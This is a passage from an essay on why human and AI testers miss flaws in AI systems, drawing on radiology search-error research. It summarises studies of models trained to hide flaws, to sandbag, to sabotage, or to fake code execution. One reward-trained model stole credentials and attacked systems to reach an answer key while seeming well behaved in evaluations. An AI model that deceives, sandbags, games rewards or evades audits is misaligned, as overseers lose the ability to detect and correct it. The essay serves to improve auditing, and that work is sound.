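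But planting a flaw can also make it artificially hard to find. AuditBench's models were specially trained not to confess, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 was easy to see. Crude training may also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined a published set of models that use a hidden rule to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one model shown in the paper gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. When the researchers retrained 80 of these models more gently, one tool for reading models' internals improved most on those that had recovered the most general ability.

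A model may also barely show its planted flaw. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Llama, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. It would be unfair to fault an auditor for missing the other six. The percentages above are more reliable because they come from Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

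Some flaws are very hard to find even though nobody hid them. Kane and colleagues studied a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. Their own test prompts didn't reveal this, and only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger it. They exposed the tendency by training the model on blatant examples while letting only a small share of the adjustable weights change. The model learned to fabricate much faster than it learned to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours the search had not found in it. An auditor using this method needs examples of the flaw but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Nobody has yet measured how often the method misses flaws.

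Narrow planted flaws can be just as hard to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that standard prompting techniques never exposed a model's planted loyalty to one politician unless the auditors already knew which politician it was.

Researchers can also let a flaw develop in training instead of writing it in. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In evaluations with no obvious grader, it appeared well behaved. The researchers concluded that it would be very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that anything was wrong. The study doesn't give a miss rate, but its flaw developed in a way that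 is closer to how a real one might arise than anything in AuditBench, and it suggests that an ordinary audit could easily have missed the flaw.

### When people do the auditing

Human audits of planted flaws are rare and small, and their results vary widely. In an early audit from 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that single runs of an Anthropic auditing agent later succeeded at the same task only 13% of the time.

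*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute, about models that hide how capable they are, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared two sandbaggers and three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, but wasn't allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team caught the sandbagger it had missed, but its overall score rose only to two out of five, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

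*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic audit that went much better in far less time. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. Anthropic's own version of Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly.

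The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but for the other two models those flags disappeared when it combined thousands of conversations into an overall report and average scores. The researcher caught the sabotage in those two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores himself.

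The difficulty of the flaw probably explains more of the difference between the two games than the number of hours does. The sandbagging team faced opponents who had designed their models to fool it, while Anthropic's saboteurs had no training in concealment and sometimes simply deleted files. The numbers are also so small that an auditor who catches half of all such saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Anthropic's auditor, who does the same job in the company's real audits, also knew that he was looking for sabotage.

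## Does finding one flaw make testers miss the next?

Experiments like AuditBench plant only one flaw in each model, so they can't show whether finding one flaw makes testers miss the next. Radiologists have been asking the same question about their own work since the 1960s. A chest X-ray can show both a broken rib and a tumour, and reporting only the rib is a serious mistake.

Two early writers on radiological error, Tuddenham and Smith, suggested that a doctor who finds an abnormality feels satisfied that the image makes sense, and stops looking too soon. This explanation gave the error its name, satisfaction of search. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), nobody tested the explanation for about 30 years. Around 2010, psychologists found the same kind of miss in students looking for the letter T among Ls. They later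 adopted the name "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. The effect can account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

The standard way to measure this effect is to compare two versions of the same chest X-ray. Both show the same real abnormality, but one also has an artificial nodule, a small spot that is easier to see. If doctors find the real abnormality less often when the nodule is present, the nodule must be the cause, because the images are otherwise identical.

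### Three explanations, and the trouble with the first

A doctor who has found a nodule might miss a fracture because she stops searching early. Or she might keep searching but look for more nodules, a bias that researchers call a perceptual set. Or the nodule might occupy so much of her attention and working memory that she looks straight at the fracture without noticing it, which is the resource-depletion account. All of these could happen in the same reading.

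The first tests counted against the idea that people miss a second flaw because they stop searching after finding the first. In 1991 a team led by Berbaum found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with an added nodule as on the same X-rays without it, even though they missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there. In 1998 the team tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they looked at the real abnormalities for just as long in both versions. In another group's study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Students searching for Ts rarely stopped right after finding the first one, and they had looked at about half of the Ts they missed.

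Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, called the idea of an early exit from search incorrect, but allowed that it seems to contribute to some errors. The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues found some support for all three explanations, but concluded that none could account for everything.

But total reading time is a poor measure of when someone stops searching. A doctor who finds a nodule spends time examining it, which can hide a shorter search elsewhere. Berbaum's team later measured the two separately in a study of chest CT scans, which are viewed as a stack of slices. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the chest, so total time hardly changed. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists may behave differently.

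Studies of students also gave some support to the idea that people miss second targets because they stop searching too early. Students who searched longer after finding a first target missed fewer second targets, even after researchers accounted for each person's ability to sustain attention. People who expected a second target also searched longer.

### More of the same, and attention used up

The best evidence for a perceptual set comes from a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 possible targets. People missed the fewest second targets when the two items were identical, such as two pistols, and more when they differed. They still missed some identical ones, so a perceptual set can't be the whole cause.

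Experience may weaken this bias. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, tested 42 students and 34 people with experience of breast imaging. Overall, participants found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in the image, but only 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another one. Students found 36.7% of second lesions that were of the same type as the first, and 18.9% of those that were of the other type. Experienced readers found about 30% of both. By this measure, they weren't biased toward the type they had already found, but they still missed most second lesions.

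Reading these mammograms may not have drawn on real clinical skill. Experienced readers were no more accurate overall than students, and both groups clicked on healthy tissue in about half of the single-lesion images. The matching lesions were also exact copies of each other, unlike real tumours.

People searching a screen miss fewer second targets if the first disappears once they click on it. In one study, clutter around a second target made people miss it more often, but clutter around a lone target made no difference. People also miss some second targets when their eyes reach them 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, a lapse in attention that psychologists call an attentional blink.

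Adamo and colleagues tried to unite the three explanations in a review. They propose that the first find stays in working memory as a template of what to look for. The template uses up capacity and draws attention towards similar targets, but it fades with time. The theory, which they describe as largely untested, would give another reason why people who search longer do better, because they are still looking when the template has faded.

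### Ghosts in the forest

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, have since made a much stronger case for early stopping. They asked 60 people, recruited online, to search photographs of forests for faint, semi-transparent faces. Each of the 60 scenes contained zero, one or two faces. The researchers used an algorithm that compared each face with the background to help them place one face where it blended in and another where it was easier to see.

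Every two-face scene also had a version with only the easy face and a version with only the hard one, and each person saw one of the three. When people spotted a face, they clicked it, rated their confidence and judged whether it looked happy or angry. They then resumed searching until they chose to end the scene. They had 30 minutes in total. In a smaller experiment, 18 radiologists recruited at a congress in Vienna searched the same forests rather than X-rays.

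| | 60 lay observers | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hard face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the hard face when an easy one was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Found the hard face after finding the easy one | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Rate to expect if the first find did no harm | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Time before giving up, having found nothing | 16.5 s | 31.9 s* |
| Time before giving up, having found the easy face | 12.8 s | 21.2 s* |

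*Includes time spent answering questions about the find. The last two rows cover only scenes in which people missed the hard face.

The third and fourth rows deal with a selection bias that had inflated many earlier results. To study what happens after a first find, researchers keep only the scenes where someone found the easy face first or found only that face. This excludes scenes where the person found the hard face first, which tend to be the ones where it was easier to spot. The single-face scenes still include these easier cases, so the comparison is unfair.

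Suppose someone looks at 100 two-face scenes and would find the hard face in 58 of them whether or not there was an easy one. In about 7 of those 58 she finds the hard face first. Without those 7 scenes, she has found 51 hard faces in 93 scenes, or 55%, so her score has dropped by three points although the easy face did nothing to her. The correction that Hollingworth and colleagues used, which another group had proposed in 2020, does the same calculation:

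expected rate = (p × q) / (p × q + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance of finding the hard face when it is alone, and q is the share of scenes in which the easy face was found first, among those where both were found. For the lay observers, the average results were p = 0.583 and q ≈ 0.88, so selection alone would produce a score of about 55%. They actually scored 46.2%. Of the apparent 12-point drop, about 3 points therefore come from selection and 9 are real.

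The timing results fit early stopping. Lay observers who had found the easy face gave up after 12.8 seconds of searching, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who had found nothing. Both figures exclude time spent reporting a face. Those who found the easy face did so after about 3.4 seconds, then kept searching for roughly another nine.

People also differed greatly in how long they kept searching after reporting an easy face. In scenes with only an easy face, Hollingworth and colleagues found that people's average time between reporting it and quitting ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer found more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54). The presence of an easy face also reduced their detection of hard faces by less, but that correlation was weaker (r = −0.32) and explains only about a tenth of the variation between people.

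This is good evidence that early stopping contributes to misses, but the researchers didn't control how long anyone searched. Careful people may search both longer and more effectively, and a fading template would produce the same correlation. A stronger test would make some people keep searching after a find and compare them with people who could stop when they liked.

The radiologists' results agree with this but are weaker evidence. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 40 participants, and each radiologist saw only six two-face scenes. A programming error also lost some of the timings, which made the individual comparison impossible. Still, radiologists search images for a living, and finding one target seemed to hurt their search for the next at least as much as it hurt everyone else's.

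### When stopping sooner is sensible

Stopping earlier after a find may be reasonable. In the forest experiment, 36 of each lay observer's 60 scenes had an easy face, and 12 of those 36 also had a hard one. Of the other 24 scenes, 12 had a hard face. So the chance that a hard face was present was one in three if a person had found an easy face, and closer to one in two if they had found nothing after a good look. Anyone who sensed this had reason to give up a little sooner after a find. Hollingworth and colleagues list the small share of two-face scenes as a possible reason people stopped early.

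Wolfe makes the related point that a berry picker who wants the most berries per hour should leave a bush when its yield falls below the average for the field, rather than strip it bare. People roughly follow this rule in a laboratory version of the task. The rule suits berries because one is as good as another, but it would be a bad rule for a radiologist, who can't make up for missing a tumour in one patient by finding an extra one in somebody else.

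A red-teamer's position is more like the radiologist's, because a chatbot also has no known limit of two flaws. Finding one early may well be a sign that the developers were careless elsewhere, so if anything, it should make the tester expect more.

### A striking failure on the first day

Suppose that on the first morning, one of the two pharmacy testers gets the chatbot to read out another customer's prescriptions. This privacy failure is unrelated to the dosing fault, which is still undiscovered and would surface in a long conversation with a bilingual parent. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on red-teamers in this position, so what follows is an analogy. The accounts differ on how the tester would come to miss the dosing fault, and researchers could in principle use the test logs to distinguish between them.

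| Explanation | What becomes of the dosing fault | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Nobody triggers it | Fewer new conversations on every subject after the first morning |
| More of the same | Nobody triggers it | As many conversations as before, mostly about privacy, and perhaps more privacy flaws |
| Attention used up | The chatbot gives the bad advice and the tester reads past it | The advice is in a transcript, probably from soon after the first find |

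Early stopping carries over fairly easily, because it is a decision about effort, and people make such decisions over days as well as seconds. A tester who has a fixed week and finds a flaw on the first day probably won't stop there, but she may feel that the test has already succeeded and try less hard from then on.

Testers with a week also seem likely to look for more flaws like the ones they have already found. The crowdworkers in the 2024 study of red-teaming exercises did something similar. They stayed with the risk area where they could easily get harmful outputs, perhaps with good reason, since they had so little time.

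The attention account is harder to apply to red-teaming. Its laboratory evidence comes from tasks in which people search letters and images within seconds, and some of it concerns the attentional blink, a lapse of half a second. A tester could still be preoccupied with the privacy failure on Wednesday, but that would be a different mechanism. The analogy works best when she reads finished transcripts, because they are fixed, like an X-ray, and either contain the flaw or don't. When she is inventing new conversations, most of what she might miss hasn't appeared on her screen.

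### Reasons that have nothing to do with perception

A tester can also miss the second flaw because following up the first takes time. She has to reproduce the privacy failure, work out what triggers it and write it up convincingly enough for the developers to believe her. If the failure appears one time in five, she needs about 25 tries on average to see it five times. The pharmacy testers in the earlier example had only three days of actual searching in a ten-day engagement, so if this work took a day, one tester would lose a third of her search time. She would be less likely to find the dosing fault, even though she was right to follow up the privacy failure.

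The brief also affects whether a tester should keep looking after she finds a flaw. If the pharmacy asked whether anyone can get past the chatbot's safeguards, the tester has her answer by lunchtime on Monday and is right to stop.

AI agents often stop at the first acceptable result when one is enough to complete the task. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes shopping agents that had to find the best product in an online shop. In the hardest version, the best product was far down the listings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages and buying something that met the request but wasn't the best choice. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Neither agent was looking for flaws, but an agent told to find "a" vulnerability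 would have a similar reason to stop after finding one.

Rewards can also discourage testers from looking for a second flaw. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Time limits ran from 30 minutes to two weeks, incentives for human testers included fixed pay and prize money, and some exercises recorded only whether an output was harmful. Finding a second way to break a system adds nothing to a score that records only whether the system broke or how long the first success took.

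*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the contestant's submissions. Contestants got no extra points for finding a more serious or more unusual failure, or for explaining what else might be wrong. This rule was reasonable for the organisers, who wanted to know whether particular defences could withstand attack, but it would be a poor way to pay the pharmacy testers.

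Automated red-teamers rewarded only for success can end up writing attacks that are more alike. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a model to attack another model over 24 rounds. In each round it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, and a judge marked each attack as a success or a failure. Nothing in the reward favoured variety. In two of the three runs, attacks on the same goal differed from one another about half as much at the end as at the start. In the third, where the attacker learned at half the speed, variety fell by about 30%.

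In the last few rounds of those first two runs, at least 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so the attacker had largely abandoned approaches that worked because another worked slightly better. Tava thinks that rewarding only success probably caused the narrowing, but each set-up had just one run, and part of the measured fall may be due to the attacks getting longer. If this explanation is right, a red-teamer can get stuck on one kind of flaw by following its reward, even with no limit on its attention.

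### Do AI searchers show the effect?

The most direct test so far suggests that finding one flaw doesn't make testers miss the next, at least on an easy task. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, showed two models images with between one and four Ts among Ls and asked how many Ts there were. If finding one T made a model overlook the others, its counts would have been too low. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact number 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%, with no sign of undercounting. But people can take in up to about four objects almost at a glance, and Wick had no human results on the same images for comparison. The models also had to keep looking after the first T because they were asked to count, and a red-teaming brief may not require testers to keep looking after the first flaw.

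Results look worse for AI in tests on computer code. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, planted one, three, five or nine security flaws in long code files and asked models to list every type of flaw present. In C files, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found 94% of flaws when there was one per file, 62% when there were three and 46% when there were nine. Pushkar and colleagues say the models in effect gave up after finding a few.

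That reading is possible, but these results don't isolate the effect of finding a first flaw. A file with nine flaws differs from a file with one in many ways, and a flaw may be harder to spot just because others are present, even if the searcher hasn't found them. Another model planted the flaws, and if it sometimes failed to plant all nine, the real success rate was higher than 46%. In Python the pattern partly reversed: the same model found 51% of lone flaws and 59% when there were nine. The models tested are also old and fairly small, so current ones may do much better.

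AI code reviewers, like radiologists, sometimes look at a fault without reporting it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something wrong in that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug itself in only 56.2%. In roughly a quarter of runs, then, the agent reported a problem in the right file but missed the bug. The other problem may have distracted the agent, or the agent may not have understood the bug. Finding out which would require testing the agents on copies of the files with the other problem removed.

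An experiment on AI auditing also planted at most one flaw in each system, so it can't answer the question either. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. In the runs where it found the flaw, it listed a median of four problems, so it usually didn't stop at one.

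In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) observed that human auditors who found one serious fault in a 90-minute audit did not always find the others in the same project. Satisfaction of search could explain this, but so could the other faults being harder to find. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some testers the pharmacy chatbot with only the dosing fault and others a copy that also leaks prescriptions, then compare how often each group reports the dosing fault.

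## How do expectations shape what a tester finds?

Testers' beliefs and wishes can narrow their search before they have found anything. People use "expectation bias" for at least three things: expecting few flaws of any kind, expecting a particular kind of flaw, and wanting the system to pass.

Suppose the two pharmacy testers hear on Monday that the chatbot runs on a thoroughly tested model, that its weak point is privacy, and that the launch party is on Friday. Each of these could make them miss the dosing fault.

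| | Where they look | What they recognise | When they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting few flaws | Fewer strange situations | Only clear-cut failures | Soon after a run of harmless answers |
| Expecting privacy leaks | Conversations about records and accounts | Leaks, but perhaps not bad dosing advice | Once they have covered privacy |
| Wanting a pass | Inside a scope that suits the product | Failures that nobody can explain away | At the end of the plan, however little it covered |

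Many experiments support what the top row says about recognising and stopping. The bottom row is mostly inference.

### Expecting few flaws

In 2005, Wolfe and two colleagues had untrained volunteers look through a long series of images and decide whether each contained a target. After every answer, the volunteers learned whether they were right. They found about 93% of the targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% of the images did, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019). This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect.

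Rarity seems to change two decisions. People give up sooner on an image in which they have found nothing, and they want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, separates this demand for evidence from the ability to tell targets from everything else. If H is the share of targets that a searcher reports and F is the share of harmless images that she reports by mistake, then:

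ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

strictness: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a tester finds 93% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of harmless images. Her d′ is 2.95 and her c is 0. If her ability stays the same but she finds only 70% of targets, her false alarm rate falls to about 0.8% and her c rises to 0.95. She can still tell targets from harmless images as well as before, but she needs more evidence before she reports one, so she misses about four times as many targets.

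The experiments mostly support this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much stricter about reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change reliably (0.13). The shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished and that the true average is lower.

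Searchers became even more reluctant to report a target when they got feedback after every answer. If the right answer is nearly always "nothing there", people learn from the feedback to say so. In experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, rarity no longer made people more reluctant when researchers withheld feedback. Red-teamers rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much rarity affects them.

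But radiologists don't get immediate feedback on routine cases either, and they still miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added cases with known cancers to a clinic's ordinary workflow, where fewer than 1% of cases show cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of the cancers there, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where half the cases had cancer. A clinic differs from a test in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

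Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays had a target, and attributed the extra misses at 10% mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, searchers miss rare targets more because of inattention than because they require strong evidence, and persuading them to accept weaker evidence wouldn't help much.

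The analogy with AI testing is closest for people who read transcripts. If four of 2,000 pharmacy transcripts contain the early-dose advice, the testers will read hundreds of harmless ones in a row. They may then skim past the fault, or read it and decide the advice is probably fine. An early eye-tracking study of radiologists suggests that the second mistake is common. In about 30% of their errors on lung nodules, the radiologists never looked at the nodule. In 25% they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, and in 45% they looked at it for longer but still got it wrong.

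Making a system safer could make its remaining flaws harder to catch. As developers remove the common flaws, people reviewing transcripts see fewer bad ones and may miss a larger share of them.

### One sentence of instructions

Expectations can also come from the brief. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, had 84 students search for Ts among Ls whose strokes were slightly out of line. Every display had 25 items, including one or two Ts. The researchers correctly told 45 students that there would be one or two targets, and told the other 39 that there would be up to two, "meaning you will find 0, 1, or 2". After 12 practice displays with feedback, everyone searched 297 displays without feedback, with up to 15 seconds for each.

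| | Told "0, 1, or 2" | Told "1 or 2" | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a hard target that was alone | 70.3% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Found an easy target that was alone | 91.0% | 94.5% | Yes |
| Search time when they missed a lone hard target | 9.4 s | 13.7 s | Yes |
| Clicked on a wrong item when a hard target was alone | 3.2% of displays | 5.8% of displays | Yes |
| Search time when they found a lone hard target | 9.6 s | 9.0 s | No |
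| Found the hard target when there was also an easy one | 64.9% | 64.9% | No |
| Found both targets when there were two | 56.2% | 53.1% | No |

Students who thought a display might be empty gave up sooner and found less. Of the 45 who knew every display had a target, 31 always kept searching for a lone hard target until they found it or time ran out. Only one of the other 39 was as persistent. The gap in hit rates appeared in the first block of displays and didn't clearly shrink over nine blocks. Without feedback, students who quit early couldn't learn that they were missing targets, so each display that looked empty seemed to confirm their belief that some displays were.

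The wording of the instructions made no difference to how well students did when a display had two targets. This fits, because the instructions differed only on whether a display could be empty. If the same holds for red-teamers, telling them that a system certainly has a flaw may keep them searching until they find one but not help them find the next.

Cox and colleagues did not randomly assign the students. They tested one group after the other, and had collected the first group's data for a different project. The group that did better had accurate information as well as a hopeful attitude. It knew that every display had something to find, so leaving one empty-handed was always a mistake. AuditBench's agents also knew there was a flaw to find. An auditor who doesn't know this may stop sooner, so these experiments could underestimate the miss rate in real audits.

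### Expecting a particular kind of flaw

Software testers tend to check that a program meets its specification, and much less often test cases the specification doesn't cover. Researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, studied it in an experiment in Oulu, Finland, and three replications.

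In Oulu, 42 master's students designed tests for a music app from its written requirements. The app could plan a trip to several concerts. A confirming test would check that it adds a chosen concert to the itinerary, while a less obvious test would check what happens to the itinerary if the user moves to another place. The students wrote far more confirming tests, and some wrote none of the less obvious kind.

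Half of the students had 30 minutes and the rest had an hour, but the extra time made no detectable difference to the balance between the two kinds of test. When Salman and colleagues combined all four experiments, however, time pressure increased the bias. Results differed between sites, and they couldn't identify why. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites experiments from other fields in which time pressure made criminal investigators rely more on their existing beliefs and increased confirmation bias in legal judgements.

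The habit seems to matter in practice, since *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) lists studies that link confirmation bias among testers to more defects in released software. AI may not easily solve the problem, because *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* gives preliminary evidence that ChatGPT also favours tests that confirm the specification.

A red-teamer is less likely to fall into this exact habit, because her job is to make the system fail, but she can become attached to a theory of how it will fail. If she thinks the chatbot leaks records, she may respond to a refusal by trying another wording, which improves her evidence about privacy but gives her none about dosing.

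Vague instructions to watch for other problems may not fix this. In laboratory searches, psychologists asked people to look for three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and three broad categories, such as furniture. People missed far more of the category items than the specific ones. A brief to find privacy leaks and "anything else harmful" similarly combines a specific target with a broad category. Radiologists can even overlook things that would be obvious to anyone looking for them. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five studies that put unexpected objects into medical images. In the best known study, most radiologists failed to notice a cartoon gorilla in a CT scan.

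### Reading someone else's findings first

A tester's expectations often come from an earlier report. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a woman whose 2015 mammogram showed a group of small calcium deposits that the radiologist judged benign. In 2020 a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious. She had a 4.5 cm area of early cancer in a region that doctors had considered stable. One case can't show how often this happens. The first reading matters because later readers may check whether anything has changed since then, and slow growth is easy to dismiss.

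Seeing an earlier opinion can strongly influence a person's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

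Few real products would be wrong so often. Experience also protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, though the study had only nine readers.

Neither study shows what happens to problems that the earlier report leaves out. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who reviewed programs containing 48 planted problems, some from scratch and others with the help of a review by GPT-4. Either way, they found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% on average, so the developers added very little when they had one.

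The AI reviews also narrowed where people looked. Across all the programs, developers who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those working from scratch. They also wrote longer reports with more minor complaints, and they didn't save time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would give reviewers a better list. But the quality of such a review would still depend heavily on what the AI had found. In a third condition, developers who were given a list of every planted problem and told that an AI had written it kept nearly the whole list.

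Seeing a single earlier comment may harm a tester's search less than seeing a full report. In an experiment with 85 developers, those who saw an earlier comment about an unusual type of bug were more likely to find another bug of that type, and no less likely to find other types. Perhaps testers treat a comment as a hint about where to look, but take a full report to mean that the work is already done.

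In the newest study of AI-assisted review, people reported many more errors when they could see the AI's findings. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), a company's reviewers checked AI-generated video ads for errors in how they showed a product. With the AI's findings on screen, reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without the findings did so in 26%. One of the two had seen the ads both ways, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

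This could mean that the AI helped people notice real errors, or that they went along with its mistaken flags. Nobody had established which scenes were wrong. On a separate set of scenes with independent labels, slightly under half of the AI's flags were right, while reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of its findings about the product. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the two figures are compatible if the main set had more errors, as it probably did.

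The reviewer who saw the ads both with and without the AI's findings also tired without them, marking 25% of scenes as wrong in the first third of the ads but only 12% in the last. With the findings on screen, the share stayed between 50% and 61%, so the AI may have prevented some of the drift that rare targets cause. It helped less with errors it had missed. When several reviewers saw a scene and at least one reported a product error, only one reported it in 26 of the 29 cases where the AI had not flagged the error, compared with 30 of the 260 where it had.

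People who check an AI's draft can also miss errors in the draft itself. In a 2025 experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The experiment doesn't show whether the same physicians would have made fewer mistakes by writing the messages themselves.

An earlier verdict can also sway a second reader that is an AI. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), AI judges corrected 21.6% of a set of errors when they worked without the earlier verdict, and 11.3% when they saw it along with other background information. Because the background information changed too, the verdict may not account for the whole drop. Warning the judges raised the figures to 29.7% and 22.5%, but a gap remained. Petri's summaries had a similar effect on AuditBench's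 investigators.

An AI judge can anchor on its own earlier verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes one that apparently judged early on that reproducibility was important for a scientific paper, then kept rating complaints about reproducibility as significant when experts mostly disagreed.

### Wanting the system to pass

A developer usually decides what outsiders will test, based on where it predicts the system could fail. Suppose the pharmacy chain expects hackers. It hires two security specialists, gives them test accounts full of fake prescriptions, and asks them to try to get the data out. This plan is sensible, but it makes the dosing fault hard to find. The specialists have no reason to ask the chatbot about a feverish child, they may not speak Spanish, and if the chatbot recommends another dose after three hours, they may not know that this is too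 soon.

The chain's wish to launch on Friday can influence its prediction, even though nobody in this example has been dishonest. A manager might sincerely think dosing is low-risk because the underlying model did well on medical exams, but she would probably examine that argument harder if it led to a month's delay. A narrow scope then produces a clean result, which supports the same prediction when the chain plans its next test.

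Outsiders can't easily tell wishful thinking from an honest mistake. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation before the GPT-4o update, and the simplest explanation is that it hadn't expected the problem to matter. Its decision to trust good scores over its experts' unease is more suggestive of wishful thinking, because the scores favoured a launch. But the scores were also more precise and came from more data, so the decision doesn't prove that wanting to launch affected OpenAI's judgement.

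Outside testers can share the developer's wish for a favourable result. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer, and an evaluator that accepts no money, such as METR, still needs the developer to grant it access next time. These incentives might affect which borderline behaviour testers report more than how they search for flaws.

Financial auditors have long faced both time pressure and pressure to please the client. Each audit has a budget of hours, and the company under audit usually pays the auditor and can choose another one later. An auditor who runs short of time may skip a step, or record it as complete without doing it, which accountants call premature sign-off. An auditor who depends on the client may complete every step and still accept the client's explanation of a doubtful figure. Extra hours would make skipped steps less likely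 but wouldn't make auditors more sceptical of the client.

Time pressure is much easier to study than independence. Researchers can set time limits in a laboratory, but the wish to keep a client may develop over years, and clients who pay more or stay longer also differ in other ways. Findings about time pressure still don't carry over neatly between professions. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), which analysed 1,270 papers, proposes that pressure causes more errors, especially in complex tasks, and affects experienced workers less. It treats these as hypotheses that still need testing in software development, and the same caution applies to AI testing.

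Testers who want to find flaws may miss fewer of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation made people less likely to miss rare targets. A developer that wants a thorough test therefore has some reason to choose testers who would enjoy proving it wrong.

### What a good guess buys

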